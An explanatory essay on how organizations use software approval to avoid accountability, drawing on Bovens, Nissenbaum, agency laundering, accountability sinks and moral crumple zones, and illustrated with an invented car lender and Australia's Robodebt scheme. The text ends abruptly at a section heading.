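# Machine approval as a shield against accountability in organizations

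## What is machine sign-off, and what does it mean to be accountable?

Machine sign-off is the practice of treating a software output as the approval an organization needs to go ahead with a decision or a piece of work. For example, a bank's scoring program turns down a loan, or a security scanner marks a new release as safe to ship, and the people downstream proceed as if a colleague had signed the form. If the result turns out to be wrong, they can say that the system approved it, which may be accurate but can also spare everyone involved from having to explain the mistake. Computer ethicists have worried about this since at least 1996, when the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that people would blame computers as if they were moral actors. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) revisits her warning for machine learning. Public scandals such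 as Robodebt, the Australian government's automated debt scheme, have also made machine sign-off a political issue.

Machine sign-off takes three forms. In the first, the software's output is the decision, as when an application scores below a cut-off and a refusal goes out without anyone reviewing it. In the second, the software produces a recommendation and a person confirms it. In the third, the software certifies somebody else's work, as when a compliance program checks that staff completed their required controls and issues a pass.

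Busuioc (2020), in *Accountable Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes fully automated decisions from mixed ones, where a human decides or reviews, and observes that public bodies mostly use the mixed kind. In the European Union, people also have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based on automation alone. On Busuioc's account, a mixed decision requires examining both how the software reached its output and how that output affected the human's judgment. Certification is further removed from the customer, who never deals with the certifying program. The people who rely on its approval are usually managers, auditors or regulators.

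### Why organizations let software approve things

Organizations have good reasons to automate approval, and some of the best evidence comes from car loans. *Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomized experiment that compared an algorithm with human underwriters, the staff who decide whether to lend and on what terms. An earlier version (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2020) puts the sample at 140,000 randomly assigned applications. The algorithm's loans earned 10.2% more profit and had a 6.8% lower default rate. The two did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but the underwriters' performance declined as loans got riskier and more complicated. The algorithm's advantage was also larger at thresholds where an underwriter's interests were likely to conflict with the employer's.

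Automation can also be fairer. Howell, Kuchler and colleagues (2024), in *Lender Automation and Racial Disparities in Credit Access*, studied the Paycheck Protection Program, the US pandemic loan scheme for small businesses. The government guaranteed these loans in full, so banks bore no credit risk. Partway through the program, some smaller banks handed application processing to a software provider. The share of their loans going to Black-owned businesses, 4.4% beforehand, rose by 6 percentage points relative to similar banks that did not make the change. Part of the rise came from making smaller loans and reaching new areas, but 4.3 points remained after controls for loan and firm characteristics. The software handled tasks such as payroll verification and did not score applicants' risk, so the finding supports automating paperwork more than automating lending decisions.

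The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture in which the law professor Eric Posner described experiments on which jurisdiction's law should govern a case. Human judges reached inconsistent results and occasionally got the facts or the law wrong, while AI models applied the rules identically every time, without error. Posner was not sure this was a virtue, since law students also apply rules rigidly and few people want them as judges.

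The advantage in lending also has limits. Khoei (2025), in *When Models Fail*, compared car loans on either side of the credit scores at which lenders switched between human and automated underwriting. The two performed about the same before the COVID-19 pandemic, but afterwards defaults on automated loans rose relative to those underwritten by humans. The human underwriters had cut loan sizes, shortened terms and discounted credit scores that pandemic relief had inflated. Models trained on calmer years could not make these adjustments.

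A manager who buys a scoring tool to make decisions faster, more consistent and more accurate is doing an ordinary part of the job. But profit and default rates cover only the loans a lender made, so they leave out good applicants whom the software turned away.

### An invented lender

In American car lending, as Khoei describes it, the dealer forwards the customer's application, the lender pulls a credit report, and a score from an outside vendor helps sort the applicant into a risk tier. Suppose one such lender uses all three forms of sign-off. Above a certain score, the loan goes through with nobody involved. Below it, the software recommends refusal and a reviewer has to click "confirm". At the end of each month, a compliance program checks that every refusal has a reviewer's confirmation and issues a pass.

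The fault involves a box on the application form for months with current employer. Self-employed people leave it blank, and the vendor's software treats a blank as zero. As an unintended result, over a year the lender refuses 1,100 self-employed applicants who met its own lending criteria.

| Person | What this person did | What this person can truthfully say |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor's engineer | Wrote the rule that reads a blank as zero, and noted it in the technical manual | "I documented it. I never saw this lender's form, and I never refused anyone." |
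| The data analyst | Connected the form to the software and tested it on past loans, nearly all of them to salaried employees | "I ran the test they asked for, it came out well, and I reported the result." |
| The manager | Bought the tool, set the cut-off, and gave reviewers about a minute per case | "I chose a product with good test results and put a human check behind it." |
| The reviewer | Clicked "confirm" on a screen showing a score and no reasons | "I followed the procedure. Nothing on the screen told me the score was wrong." |
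| The executive | Approved the program and told the regulator that a person reviews every refusal | "Every report that reached me was a pass." |

All of these statements are true, but they leave things out. The engineer could have made the software stop at a blank box. The analyst could have asked who was missing from the old loans. The manager chose the one-minute pace, and the reviewer never used the button for overriding the score. The executive's monthly pass was accurate, but it showed only that someone had confirmed every refusal.

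### Accountability as a relation

Whether any of the five is accountable depends on what the word means, and in political talk it can mean nearly anything good. Mark Bovens, a Dutch professor of public administration, compared the term to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". His *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) proposed a much narrower sense, in which accountability is a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Most of the later work on algorithms borrows this definition.

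The actor can be a person or a whole organization. The forum is whoever the actor owes the account to, such as a manager, a court, a parliament, an audit office or, in some settings, a journalist. It need not be the actor's boss, since courts and professional disciplinary boards question people they did not hire.

Accountability differs from publicity because it includes a duty to explain. The actor must feel obliged, by statute or only by custom, to come forward and address a particular forum that can answer back, so a press release does not count. For the same reason, Bovens treats transparency as useful to accountability but not sufficient for it. If the lender put its whole scoring formula on its website, nobody there would yet have to answer a question about it. Control also differs from accountability, because when the manager orders reviewers to slow down, their conduct changes but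 nobody has explained anything.

Judgment and consequences come last, and scholars have disagreed about whether the definition needs consequences at all. Bovens thinks it does, because the possibility of consequences distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. Consequences only have to be possible, so a forum that is satisfied with the explanation has still held someone to account. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anybody but often get people redress. A fine, a ruined reputation and a veto of the decision all count as consequences.

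Suppose one of the 1,100 applicants phones the lender and hears that the system declined the application. The applicant can ask questions, but the person on the phone has no duty to justify the refusal, and nobody faces consequences if the explanation is poor. The call therefore involves no accountability in Bovens's sense. For that, the applicant has to bring the case before a forum with some power, such as a regulator, an ombudsman or a court. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) builds this into the definition of accountability by adding the affected public as a third party beside actor and forum, on the ground that people harmed by an algorithm need a way to seek redress.

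A forum also needs a standard to judge the actor against. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for applications built on language models, lists standards as a separate element of the accountability relation, along with the process by which the forum calls on the actor to explain. In the lender's case, the judgment depends on which standard the forum uses. The tool may look excellent when measured by default rates, even though it failed 1,100 times by the lender's own criteria.

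That leaves the matter of whom the forum should call. Outsiders can rarely work out who contributed what inside a large organization, a difficulty known as the problem of many hands. Bovens describes four ways around it:

- Treat the organization as the actor. The regulator fines the lender and does not trouble itself with who did what.
- Start at the top. The executive answers to the outside world, then calls the manager to account, who calls the reviewer.
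- Hold any member answerable for the whole. This is simple and usually unjust, since the reviewer would carry as much as the executive.
- Judge each person by their actual contribution, as a medical tribunal does with a physician. Bovens finds this the most adequate morally. It also demands the most evidence.

The software itself cannot be the accountable party. Busuioc insists that the actors are still human: the providers who build a system and the bodies that buy and use it. A language model can produce an explanation on request, but Posner cautioned in a lecture that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its output. And no forum can impose consequences that would matter to a scoring tool.

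### What accountability is not

Three related ideas get confused with accountability, and a story from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart helps to separate them. In Rubel, Castro and Pham's retelling in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, a ship's captain gets drunk and wrecks the ship, a court convicts the captain of criminal negligence, and the captain's employer has to pay for the losses.

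Causal contribution means helping to explain an outcome, as the captain's drinking helps explain the wreck. In the lender's case, all five people contributed causally, and so did whoever designed the box on the form, so causation alone does little to settle who is accountable.

Moral responsibility requires more. Most accounts require a causal connection to the outcome, some ability to foresee it, and freedom to act otherwise, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The engineer was causally connected to the outcome but had never seen the lender's form. The reviewer had an override button but only a minute and no information, so reasonable people could disagree about how free the reviewer was to act otherwise.

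Legal liability means having to pay or suffer a penalty under the law. The captain's employer is liable despite neither steering the ship nor drinking. A forum such as a court can impose liability, but a lender can also settle a claim and pay without any employee explaining anything.

Accountability is distinct from all of these. Cooper and colleagues point out that an actor who did not directly cause the harm may still be designated as accountable because of a position in the hierarchy, an ability to explain, or the money to pay. The executive can be accountable for the 1,100 refusals without being to blame, and a manager who deserves plenty of blame can avoid having to answer to any forum.

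Moral responsibility and accountability are not fully separate. Rubel and colleagues hold that being morally responsible for something is the same as being a person who ought to give an account of it. This is close to Bovens's view, except that for Bovens an accountable person has to give an account. A shield lets someone who ought to give an account avoid having to. Cooper and colleagues treat the moral and relational ideas of accountability as addressing different but overlapping problems, since being to blame for a harm is almost always sufficient reason to make someone answer for it.

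### The accountability shield

An accountability shield is an appeal to machine approval that makes a person less likely to have to explain themselves or face consequences. A manager who tells the regulator "the software refused it" and then explains the blank box, the one-minute reviews and the choice of cut-off has given an account, so those words alone are not a shield. An attempted shield can also fail, because a forum may hear the excuse and blame the speaker anyway.

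Machine approval can shield people from accountability in two ways. One is diffusion, in which responsibility spreads over so many people that nobody holds enough of it to be worth calling to account. The lender described above is an example, and diffusion requires no bad faith. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, finds the same pattern between companies: a vendor's update can introduce an error into a product without the deploying firm knowing, and each party can plausibly blame another. The study calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment.

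In laundering, someone is responsible but passes the responsibility off as the system's. Rubel and colleagues give an example that doesn't involve a computer. A department chair wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but fears the reaction. So the chair appoints a committee of people known to oppose the subject, then tells angry colleagues that the committee decided. The excuse is hard to attack because the committee did help cause the outcome. But the chair deceives colleagues by presenting the committee as neutral and hiding the chair's own role.

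In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) see a similar pair of dangers in AI, with accountability either spread across too many actors or directed at a machine that cannot bear it. They cite earlier work in which organizations exploit the absence of accountability as a resource. They also argue that some arrangements make accountability impossible, however hard people try. The lender's arrangement is not one of those, because all five people can be identified and are able to answer questions.

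The lender's case would be laundering rather than diffusion if the manager had wanted to stop lending to the self-employed, knew how the software read a blank box, bought it for that reason, and answered complaints by saying that a neutral score had decided. The engineer, the analyst, the reviewer and the executive would do exactly what they did before, and the applicants would receive the same letter. The difference might show up only in the manager's emails from the month of the purchase, which a court or a regulator could perhaps get but an applicant on the telephone could not.

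## How does responsibility get lost when software approves a decision?

Diffusion and laundering are broad labels, and a regulator seeking an answer from the lender would need something more specific, such as the four barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum named in a 1996 article. She took from the philosopher Joel Feinberg the idea that people are to blame for a harm when they caused it through some faulty action, and she called people accountable when they step forward to answer for such a harm. She feared that computers would lead fewer people to step forward, either because they didn't know who was to blame or because they wanted to avoid blame. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, revisited the four barriers in 2022 and concluded that machine learning had strengthened them.

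### Nissenbaum's four barriers

When many people contribute to a harm, it is hard to see who caused it. This is called the problem of **many hands**, and the phrase appears in the title of Dennis Thompson's 1980 article on the moral responsibility of public officials. Nissenbaum found the problem at several levels of computing. No single person in a software company makes all the decisions, separate groups write separate modules, programs depend on other programs, and sometimes the hardware is at fault. Machine learning adds the people who frame the task, choose the data, train the model and monitor it afterwards. Many of them start from a model that another company trained, which many people also helped build. Even so, Cooper and colleagues consider tracing such harms a technical challenge that people can meet.

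An insider at the lender with the technical manual and the test file could do it in an afternoon, but an applicant can see neither document.

**Bugs** make it hard to see whether anyone was at fault. Nissenbaum used the word for errors in modeling, design and coding, which programmers tend to describe as inevitable in any large system. If an error was inevitable, nobody was careless. But the standard for what is inevitable changes. Better debugging tools can turn an excusable slip into negligence, while machine learning has made some errors easier to excuse, because a statistical model will always misclassify some cases and many experts regard that as normal. The lender could make its error sound like bad luck by announcing that a "glitch" had affected 1,100 applications, even though the software did exactly what the engineer wrote and documented. A test on a few dozen self-employed applicants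 would probably have exposed the problem.

**The computer works as a scapegoat** because it helped cause the harm. Once people have one explanation for an injury, they tend to underrate what humans contributed. Nissenbaum compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting.

Cooper and colleagues add a statistical version. Suppose engineers promise that a tumor detector will be 94% accurate in use, and it is. They can tell any patient it misdiagnosed that the model is performing as expected, as if no human had chosen to accept that margin of error. If a forum won't accept the error rate as a scapegoat for one person's injury, the speaker can call that case a bug, and if the forum rejects that too, the speaker can go back to the error rate. The lender's manager could alternate like this for a while, since the tool had tested well and the blank box looks like a glitch.

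**Ownership without liability** is the simplest of the four. Software companies claim strong property rights in their products but disclaim responsibility for damage their products cause, in license terms that customers click through. Suppose the vendor's contract treats the scoring rules as a trade secret and disclaims all liability for refused loans. An applicant's lawyer would then have trouble both reading the rules and recovering anything from the vendor. Cooper and colleagues favor strict liability for a range of these harms, which means that whoever is best placed to prevent the harm pays for it without anyone having to prove fault. That would compensate the 1,100 applicants, though it wouldn't necessarily get them an explanation.

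### Agency laundering

These barriers can exist without anybody wanting them. Agency laundering, by contrast, is something a person or an organization does. On Rubel and colleagues' definition, a person launders their agency when five conditions hold:

1. The person is morally responsible for some domain.
2. The person ensures that something or someone else (a process, a committee, a program) has part of the causal responsibility in that domain.
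3. The person openly or implicitly credits this substitute with morally relevant qualities, such as neutrality or reliability.
4. Through the second and third steps, the person obscures how much they themselves contributed.
5. As a result, the person fails to give an adequate account of events for which they are morally responsible.

The fifth condition separates laundering from ordinary delegation. The department chair who packed a committee with opponents of a subject was laundering. Rubel and colleagues imagine a second chair who also wants the subject gone and knows that any full committee would vote to abolish it. This chair hands over the decision out of a commitment to democratic governance. The result is equally predictable, but the second chair only has to explain why there is a committee, and can do so honestly.

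The ride-hailing company Uber uses its app to remind drivers when they are close to an earnings goal, which gets them to drive longer. Uber has been open about this, so Rubel and colleagues don't consider it laundering. The app also encourages drivers to work when it predicts high "surge" fares. The extra drivers then help bring fares back down, and some arrive to find only the normal rate. Travis Kalanick, then Uber's chief executive, said of surge pricing that "the market is setting the price." But Uber had designed the pricing system and sent the prompts, and a disappointed driver would want that explained.

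The honest version of the lender's manager can also meet the definition, despite never meaning to exclude the self-employed. The manager is in charge of approvals and bought the tool, so the first two conditions hold. The third holds once the lender treats a score as reliable enough to refuse someone. The last two seem to hold if the manager answers every complaint by saying that a neutral score decided, without mentioning the cut-off or the one-minute reviews. Rubel and colleagues think inadvertent laundering fits their definition but leave open how serious a wrong it is. The manager's emails might therefore matter more to how badly the manager behaved than to whether any laundering took place.

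Applying the definition also requires people to agree beforehand on what a person should have to account for. In 2017 the news organization ProPublica found that Facebook's automated system let advertisers target an anti-Semitic category of users. Facebook answered that it had never intended or anticipated this use. Rubel and colleagues call this a clear case of laundering, but acknowledge that Facebook's specific responsibilities are controversial. Someone who thinks a platform only passes messages along would say the case fails the definition's first condition. The lender would have a weaker objection, because the 1,100 applicants met its own criteria.

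### Accountability sinks

A complaint can also disappear without anyone giving a misleading answer. In *The Unaccountability Machine*, the economist Dan Davies uses the term "accountability sink" for a system that delegates decisions to a rule book or standard procedures, so that nobody can identify the source of a mistake. Interviewed for Salon's *Why the world stopped making sense* (2025), he described the result as a decision with "no identifiable human being as its owner."

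The book also has a more practical test, quoted in Working Library's *Accountability sinks*: a sink "has to break a link." It must stop the reactions of people affected by a decision from changing how the system operates. In that piece's example, a hotel executive cuts the cleaning staff to improve the balance sheet. Later, a guest arrives to find no room ready. The clerk can offer a voucher but cannot tell the executive what happened.

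The lender meets this test for a sink, and the link is broken at both the application form and the telephone line. The form has no box for "I work for myself," and a computer can only process data it is equipped to receive, as *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (Blog of the APA, 2023) points out. The person who answers the telephone can't change a refusal. The monthly report counts confirmations but not complaints. Sending the manager a weekly list of complaints sorted by occupation might have exposed the fault within a month or two.

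Laundering and sinks can therefore occur separately. A manager who fixes every wrongful refusal but lies about the cause is laundering without a sink. If the manager is candid but no applicant can reach them, there is a sink but no laundering.

Davies also proposes a "fundamental law of accountability," which says that people can be accountable for a decision exactly to the extent that they can change it. This seems too strong if accountability means answering to a forum, since a court can question an executive about years-old refusals that can no longer be changed. But the law is useful for spotting an accountability sink quickly, since one sign of a sink is that the only person a complainant can reach has no power over the decision.

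Davies is less hostile to accountability sinks than the name suggests. He told Salon that he set out to write about how terrible managers were and spent about a year on it before having an "attack of intellectual honesty." No one could run a modern economy if individuals had to make and personally answer for every decision. Some delegation to rules is desirable, since people want a judge to follow the written law rather than personal whim. In a newsletter post, *the plurality of accountability (sinks)*, he distinguishes between sinks that managers create to protect themselves and sinks that result from making decisions on an industrial scale.

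The post borrows an example from Mark Bovens and Paul 't Hart, the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. An investigator could blame managers at the contractor Morton Thiokol, who overruled their own engineers' warnings about rubber seals in cold weather. The investigator could also blame poor communication between the contractor and NASA, the budget pressure behind NASA's launch schedule, or NASA's shift from canceling a launch over any concern to launching unless someone identified a specific danger. These explanations can all be true at once, and the investigator's choice among them may depend on whom they want to find responsible.

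At first, scale is enough to explain how responsibility gets lost at the lender, because nobody designed the reporting to hide anything. It would no longer be enough if someone proposed counting complaints and the manager refused.

Masley disagrees that software makes this worse, arguing in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* that problems with a big company's software are easier to identify than problems with people, that the company is easier to pressure, and that the software is easier to reprogram. The lender example partly supports this. Changing one rule would end the wrongful refusals, whereas a prejudice shared by forty loan officers could take years to remove. But someone able to change the rule has to hear about the problem first, and a sink prevents that. A Working Library argues instead that AI only expands the protection from accountability that large organizations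 already gave themselves, so methods that failed against a corporation are unlikely to work better against an algorithm.

A sink will probably last longer if the people inside it think it is right. In *Artificial intelligence and rationalized unaccountability* (2020), Vesa and Tienari use "rationalized unaccountability" for an ideological state in which algorithms exert power and control, which they call a populism of elites. Nguyen and colleagues apply the idea more practically, saying that organizations present AI as objective and independent of human influence, which shields them from consequences. At the lender, staff would say that the score is just mathematics, after everyone has forgotten that the manager picked the cut-off.

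It's hard to know how common this is. Vesa and Tienari's essay contains no measurements. When Nguyen and colleagues looked for narratives that treat AI as inevitable or too complex to govern, they found 27 passages in 15 academic papers but only 4 in 27 interviews with people who work on AI. They suggest that practitioners either don't recognize such narratives or take them for granted. Scholars may also be overestimating how common this is.

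### The moral crumple zone

Blame can also fall heavily on one person instead of being spread out or disappearing. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases where people hold a human operator responsible for the behavior of an automated system that the operator had limited control over. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technological system, at the expense of the nearest human. Elish adds that this can happen accidentally or intentionally.

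One of Elish's main examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. After a blockage shut down the reactor, a relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the uranium core melted. Elish doesn't deny that they made mistakes. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in the steam generator tank, so they had to infer it from another tank, which misleadingly stayed full. Plant managers had also left a recurring filter problem unfixed and directed workers to test valves in a way that saved time and money. Newspapers still ran headlines about human error. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident.

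Three Mile Island shows how a crumple zone can arise, but it takes experiments to find out how often people assign blame this way, since a few famous accidents can't show that.

The reviewer is in the lender's crumple zone. Every refusal in the second group has a reviewer's click recorded beside it, and the reviewer could have pressed an override button but didn't. This makes the reviewer look culpable, at least to anyone who doesn't know about the bare score and the one-minute pace.

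One organization can easily produce both effects, because it answers to different people at different times. For example, it might spend a year telling applicants who telephone that the system declined them, without naming anyone responsible. Then a journalist counts the refusals and the regulator opens an inquiry. An executive now explains that the software only makes recommendations, and that a human reviewer confirmed each one and failed to override them. Neither statement is false. The organization names someone only when the regulator asks, because the regulator has the power to demand a name and the applicants did not, and it names the most junior person available.

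The human check in this story helped the executive but not the applicants. More generally, Rubel and colleagues say that a human in the loop can be a means of laundering just as well as a machine can. Cooper and colleagues describe a related move, "the human user as scapegoat," in which a company says the user misused a product whose interface or expected use was unclear. They cite Tesla's response to accidents involving its Autopilot driving feature.

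According to an article on AIhub, the person in the crumple zone also quietly corrects the system's errors before they cause harm, and others then credit the system with being reliable. If an earlier reviewer at the lender had phoned applicants whenever the employment box was blank and filled in the answer, the tool would have looked more accurate than it was, perhaps accurate enough for the manager to cut the review time to a minute.

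### Is there a real responsibility gap?

In every case so far, somebody could have acted differently, even if outsiders had trouble finding out who. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that learning machines cause harms for which no such person exists.

The argument starts from control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose among alternatives. With ordinary machines, an operating manual transfers control from maker to user by stating what the device will do. The manual can be unwritten, as with a candle. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, that person is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is, because nobody expects candles to explode.

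A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, so no manual can specify its behavior in advance. Matthias describes an elevator that adapts to traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, at considerable cost. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and it wasn't a defect in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such actions to be responsible for them. He says society must either give up these machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

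The lender's case doesn't fall into this gap, because a person wrote the rule about blanks and put it in the manual, and the software never learned anything. The argument would begin to apply if the vendor's model kept updating on repayment data and learned on its own to count a blank box against an applicant.

Even then, critics can reply that somebody chose to deploy a model that rewrites its own rules. Rubel and colleagues discuss another of Matthias's examples, a robotic toy that learns its way around a home and injures a child. They imagine that the manufacturer sold it without fully testing whether it could knock over a toddler. The manufacturer would then have to explain the sale, however unpredictable the toy's movements were. Pointing to a responsibility gap would itself be a way for the manufacturer to launder its agency. Rubel and colleagues don't claim to have shown that real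 gaps never occur.

Matthias anticipated part of this reply in a footnote, where he concedes that the elevator's manufacturer might be responsible for selling such elevators without properly advertising the dangers. He treats that as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safe alternative to sell. So the two sides are partly discussing different events, with Matthias asking who is to blame for the half hour on the 34th floor and the critics asking who should answer for installing the elevator. If the seller disclosed the risks, tested thoroughly and had good reasons for using a learning system, one can accept the critics' point and still find nobody to blame for that half hour.

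Goetze (2022) accepts that there may be no human who is blameworthy for what an autonomous system does, but argues that computing professionals still have a moral obligation to take responsibility for the harm because of their special connection to the system. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) criticize both those who dismiss the responsibility gap as a false problem and those who expect a new technical or legal tool to close it. They recommend designing systems, including the people and institutions around them, to respond to the relevant human reasons and capacities.

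The dispute matters less for accountability than it might seem, because a forum can question even people who aren't to blame. But it does affect what the forum can fairly do after hearing them.

### Arrangements in which nobody can answer

Nguyen and colleagues focus on accountability rather than blame. They compare being accountable to being a company director. Expertise alone doesn't make someone a director; an institution has to appoint them, and they have to be capable of filling the role. They argue that in some combinations of people, software and institutions, nobody capable of filling the accountable role is available, which they call "constitutive AI unaccountability."

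To find the conditions that produce it, they searched one database in March 2026 and narrowed 472 results, plus works found through citations, to 15 papers. They then reanalyzed interviews with 27 AI professionals, 13 of them technical, 7 legal and 7 who study AI in its social setting. One engineering manager said that "we cannot put an algorithm to jail." They derived 20 conditions from the papers and interviews and wrote a diagnostic question for each. Some conditions appeared only in the interviews. In 20 passages, for instance, practitioners showed no awareness of, or contact with, the accountability standards for their own work.

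The claim that no amount of effort would help applies only to effort within an arrangement that stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues place their conditions on a continuum. Existing measures can fix the problems at one end, such as when no one in a company has clear responsibility. Problems in the middle require new rules or incentives, which the people who benefit from the current ones will resist. Accountability is impossible in principle only at the far end, and the example there is holding the AI system itself to account, since it can't experience punishment or remorse. The options in those cases are to make humans liable regardless of fault or to restrict the use of the system. Critics who say that someone chose to deploy the system could accept nearly all of this.

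The evidence also has limits. The interviews came from a broader project and weren't designed to cover all these conditions. One researcher coded all the transcripts, although the team reviewed the codes together. Nguyen and colleagues tried the questions on only one system, the open-source AI agent OpenClaw, and detected 17 of the 20 conditions. They describe it as the most autonomous agent with public documentation, so the high count may partly reflect that choice of system.

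The lender makes an easier test. Five of the questions, reworded to fit it, give these answers:

| Question | Answer at the lender | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a specific person answer for bad outcomes? | No. Five people contributed and the lender has designated none of them. | Naming someone |
| Can anyone trace a bad outcome to a particular decision? | Yes. The rule about blanks is in the manual. | No change needed |
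| Do people use their own judgment when the software gives an answer? | No. The reviewer never overrode a score. | More time, and reasons on the screen |
| Can the person formally responsible intervene? | Only partly. The reviewer can override one refusal but can't change the rule or the cut-off. | Giving the job to someone who can |
| Does accountability survive pressure for speed and profit? | No. Reviews take about a minute. | Paying for slower reviews |

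The lender could make all of these changes without a new law or a better model. The last one would cost money every month, and the manager who set the one-minute pace would have to ask for it.

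## What happened in Robodebt, and who answered for it?

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government's Robodebt scheme demanded that hundreds of thousands of people repay welfare benefits, in many cases money they did not owe. The central rule behind these demands was deliberate, unlike the invented lender's oversight about a blank box, and government lawyers had questioned it before the scheme began. A royal commission, a disciplinary taskforce, an anti-corruption commission and the Federal Court have since examined the scheme, leaving an unusually full record of who did what.

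The Department of Human Services paid benefits through its Centrelink offices and built the debt system, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy and the law behind it.

### How the system produced a debt

Australian law ties a person's benefit to what they actually earn each fortnight, so that someone without work for a few weeks gets help in those weeks. Recipients therefore declared their income by the fortnight, whereas an employer could give the tax office a single figure for the whole year. In an overview chapter, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the Royal Commission set out how the scheme combined these records:

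1. A computer compared the wages that employers had reported to the tax office with the income the recipient had declared.
2. Where the figures differed, Human Services sent the recipient a letter telling them to go online and explain.
3. If the recipient didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference, or agreed with the employer's figure, the system divided the wages evenly across the fortnights in the period the employer had given. This was often the full year.
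4. Wherever the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid that fortnight, the system raised a debt, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.
5. The department then collected the money by cutting current benefits, hiring debt collectors or taking tax refunds.

Suppose a shop worker earns A$26,000 in the first 13 fortnights of the tax year, then loses the job and draws benefits for the other 13. The worker truthfully declares no income while on benefits. The employer reports A$26,000 for the year. Averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, so the worker appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits.

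The size of the debt depends on how quickly the benefit falls as income rises. The figures below use an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged income | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit paid | A$0 | A$500 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | Not applicable | A$50 |
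| False debt | A$0 | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights the false debt comes to A$5,850, or A$6,435 with the penalty. The average gives the correct total for the year but doesn't match the worker's actual income in any fortnight. It understates income in the first half of the year, but the worker drew no benefit then and so gets no credit to offset the debt. If the employer had given exact dates, the system would have spread the wages over the right 13 fortnights and found no debt.

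Replying to the letter did not necessarily help. People who logged on were shown the employer's name and the total, and could confirm both. An honest person in the shop worker's position might well confirm the total because it is correct, but the department did not warn people that it would then average the figure and raise a debt.

Human Services had matched tax data for years before Robodebt, but had treated a mismatch only as a reason to investigate. Compliance officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the strongest signs of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, used their legal powers to get pay details from the employer. The new scheme covered 866,857 mismatches from three past tax years and left recipients to disprove the debt. Some had to find payslips from five years earlier, although some of their employers had since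 closed and the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months.

Many never saw the letter, because the department used whatever address it had on file. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people contacted the department. By 27 January 2017, the department had used averaged earnings to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

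### From the first legal advice to the court concession

In late 2014, lawyers at Social Services warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which required actual fortnightly income, and a policy adviser there warned that the debts might be wrong. In a February 2015 briefing, Human Services officials passed the concern on to two ministers and told them the plan would need new legislation. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the briefing on 20 February, agreeing that the departments should develop the idea and work on the legal changes.

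A Cabinet committee approved the plan on 25 March. By then the proposal no longer mentioned averaging or legal risk. It stated that no legislation was needed and that the department would assess income the same way as before. Yet officials still planned 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only from A$1.2 billion to A$1.1 billion. In its overview, the Royal Commission concluded from this that nobody closely involved could credibly have believed the plan had fundamentally changed.

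Human Services ran a trial with about 1,000 people. After the full launch in September 2016, it sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its officers had once reviewed in a year. By January 2017, news outlets were reporting many false debts, and there were reports of a young man's suicide. Human Services paused the system, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, opened an inquiry.

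Social Services then got a new opinion from one of its own lawyers, who wrote that the government could use averages "as a last resort" but cited no statute or case. Officials sent this opinion to the Ombudsman without the 2014 advice. When the Ombudsman pressed for any earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 advice and said the scheme had since changed to let recipients correct the data, although that had been part of the plan from the start. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported technical problems but concluded that the scheme's rules accurately reflected the law. Human Services resumed averaging that August.

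The department had several more chances to stop. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, canceled some debts because an average alone couldn't prove an overpayment. Human Services complied in each case but neither appealed nor changed its method. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so few outsiders would have known. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked the firm to finalize it.

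In 2019 two recipients took their cases to the Federal Court. In the first, *Masterton*, government lawyers advised in March that averaging had no basis in statute. Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case, rather than asking the court to decide. That September the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers, confirmed that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without further evidence. The government settled the second case, *Amato*, and the court made a declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on tax data alone. It later agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to cancel a further A$1.751 billion of debts.

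### The settlements

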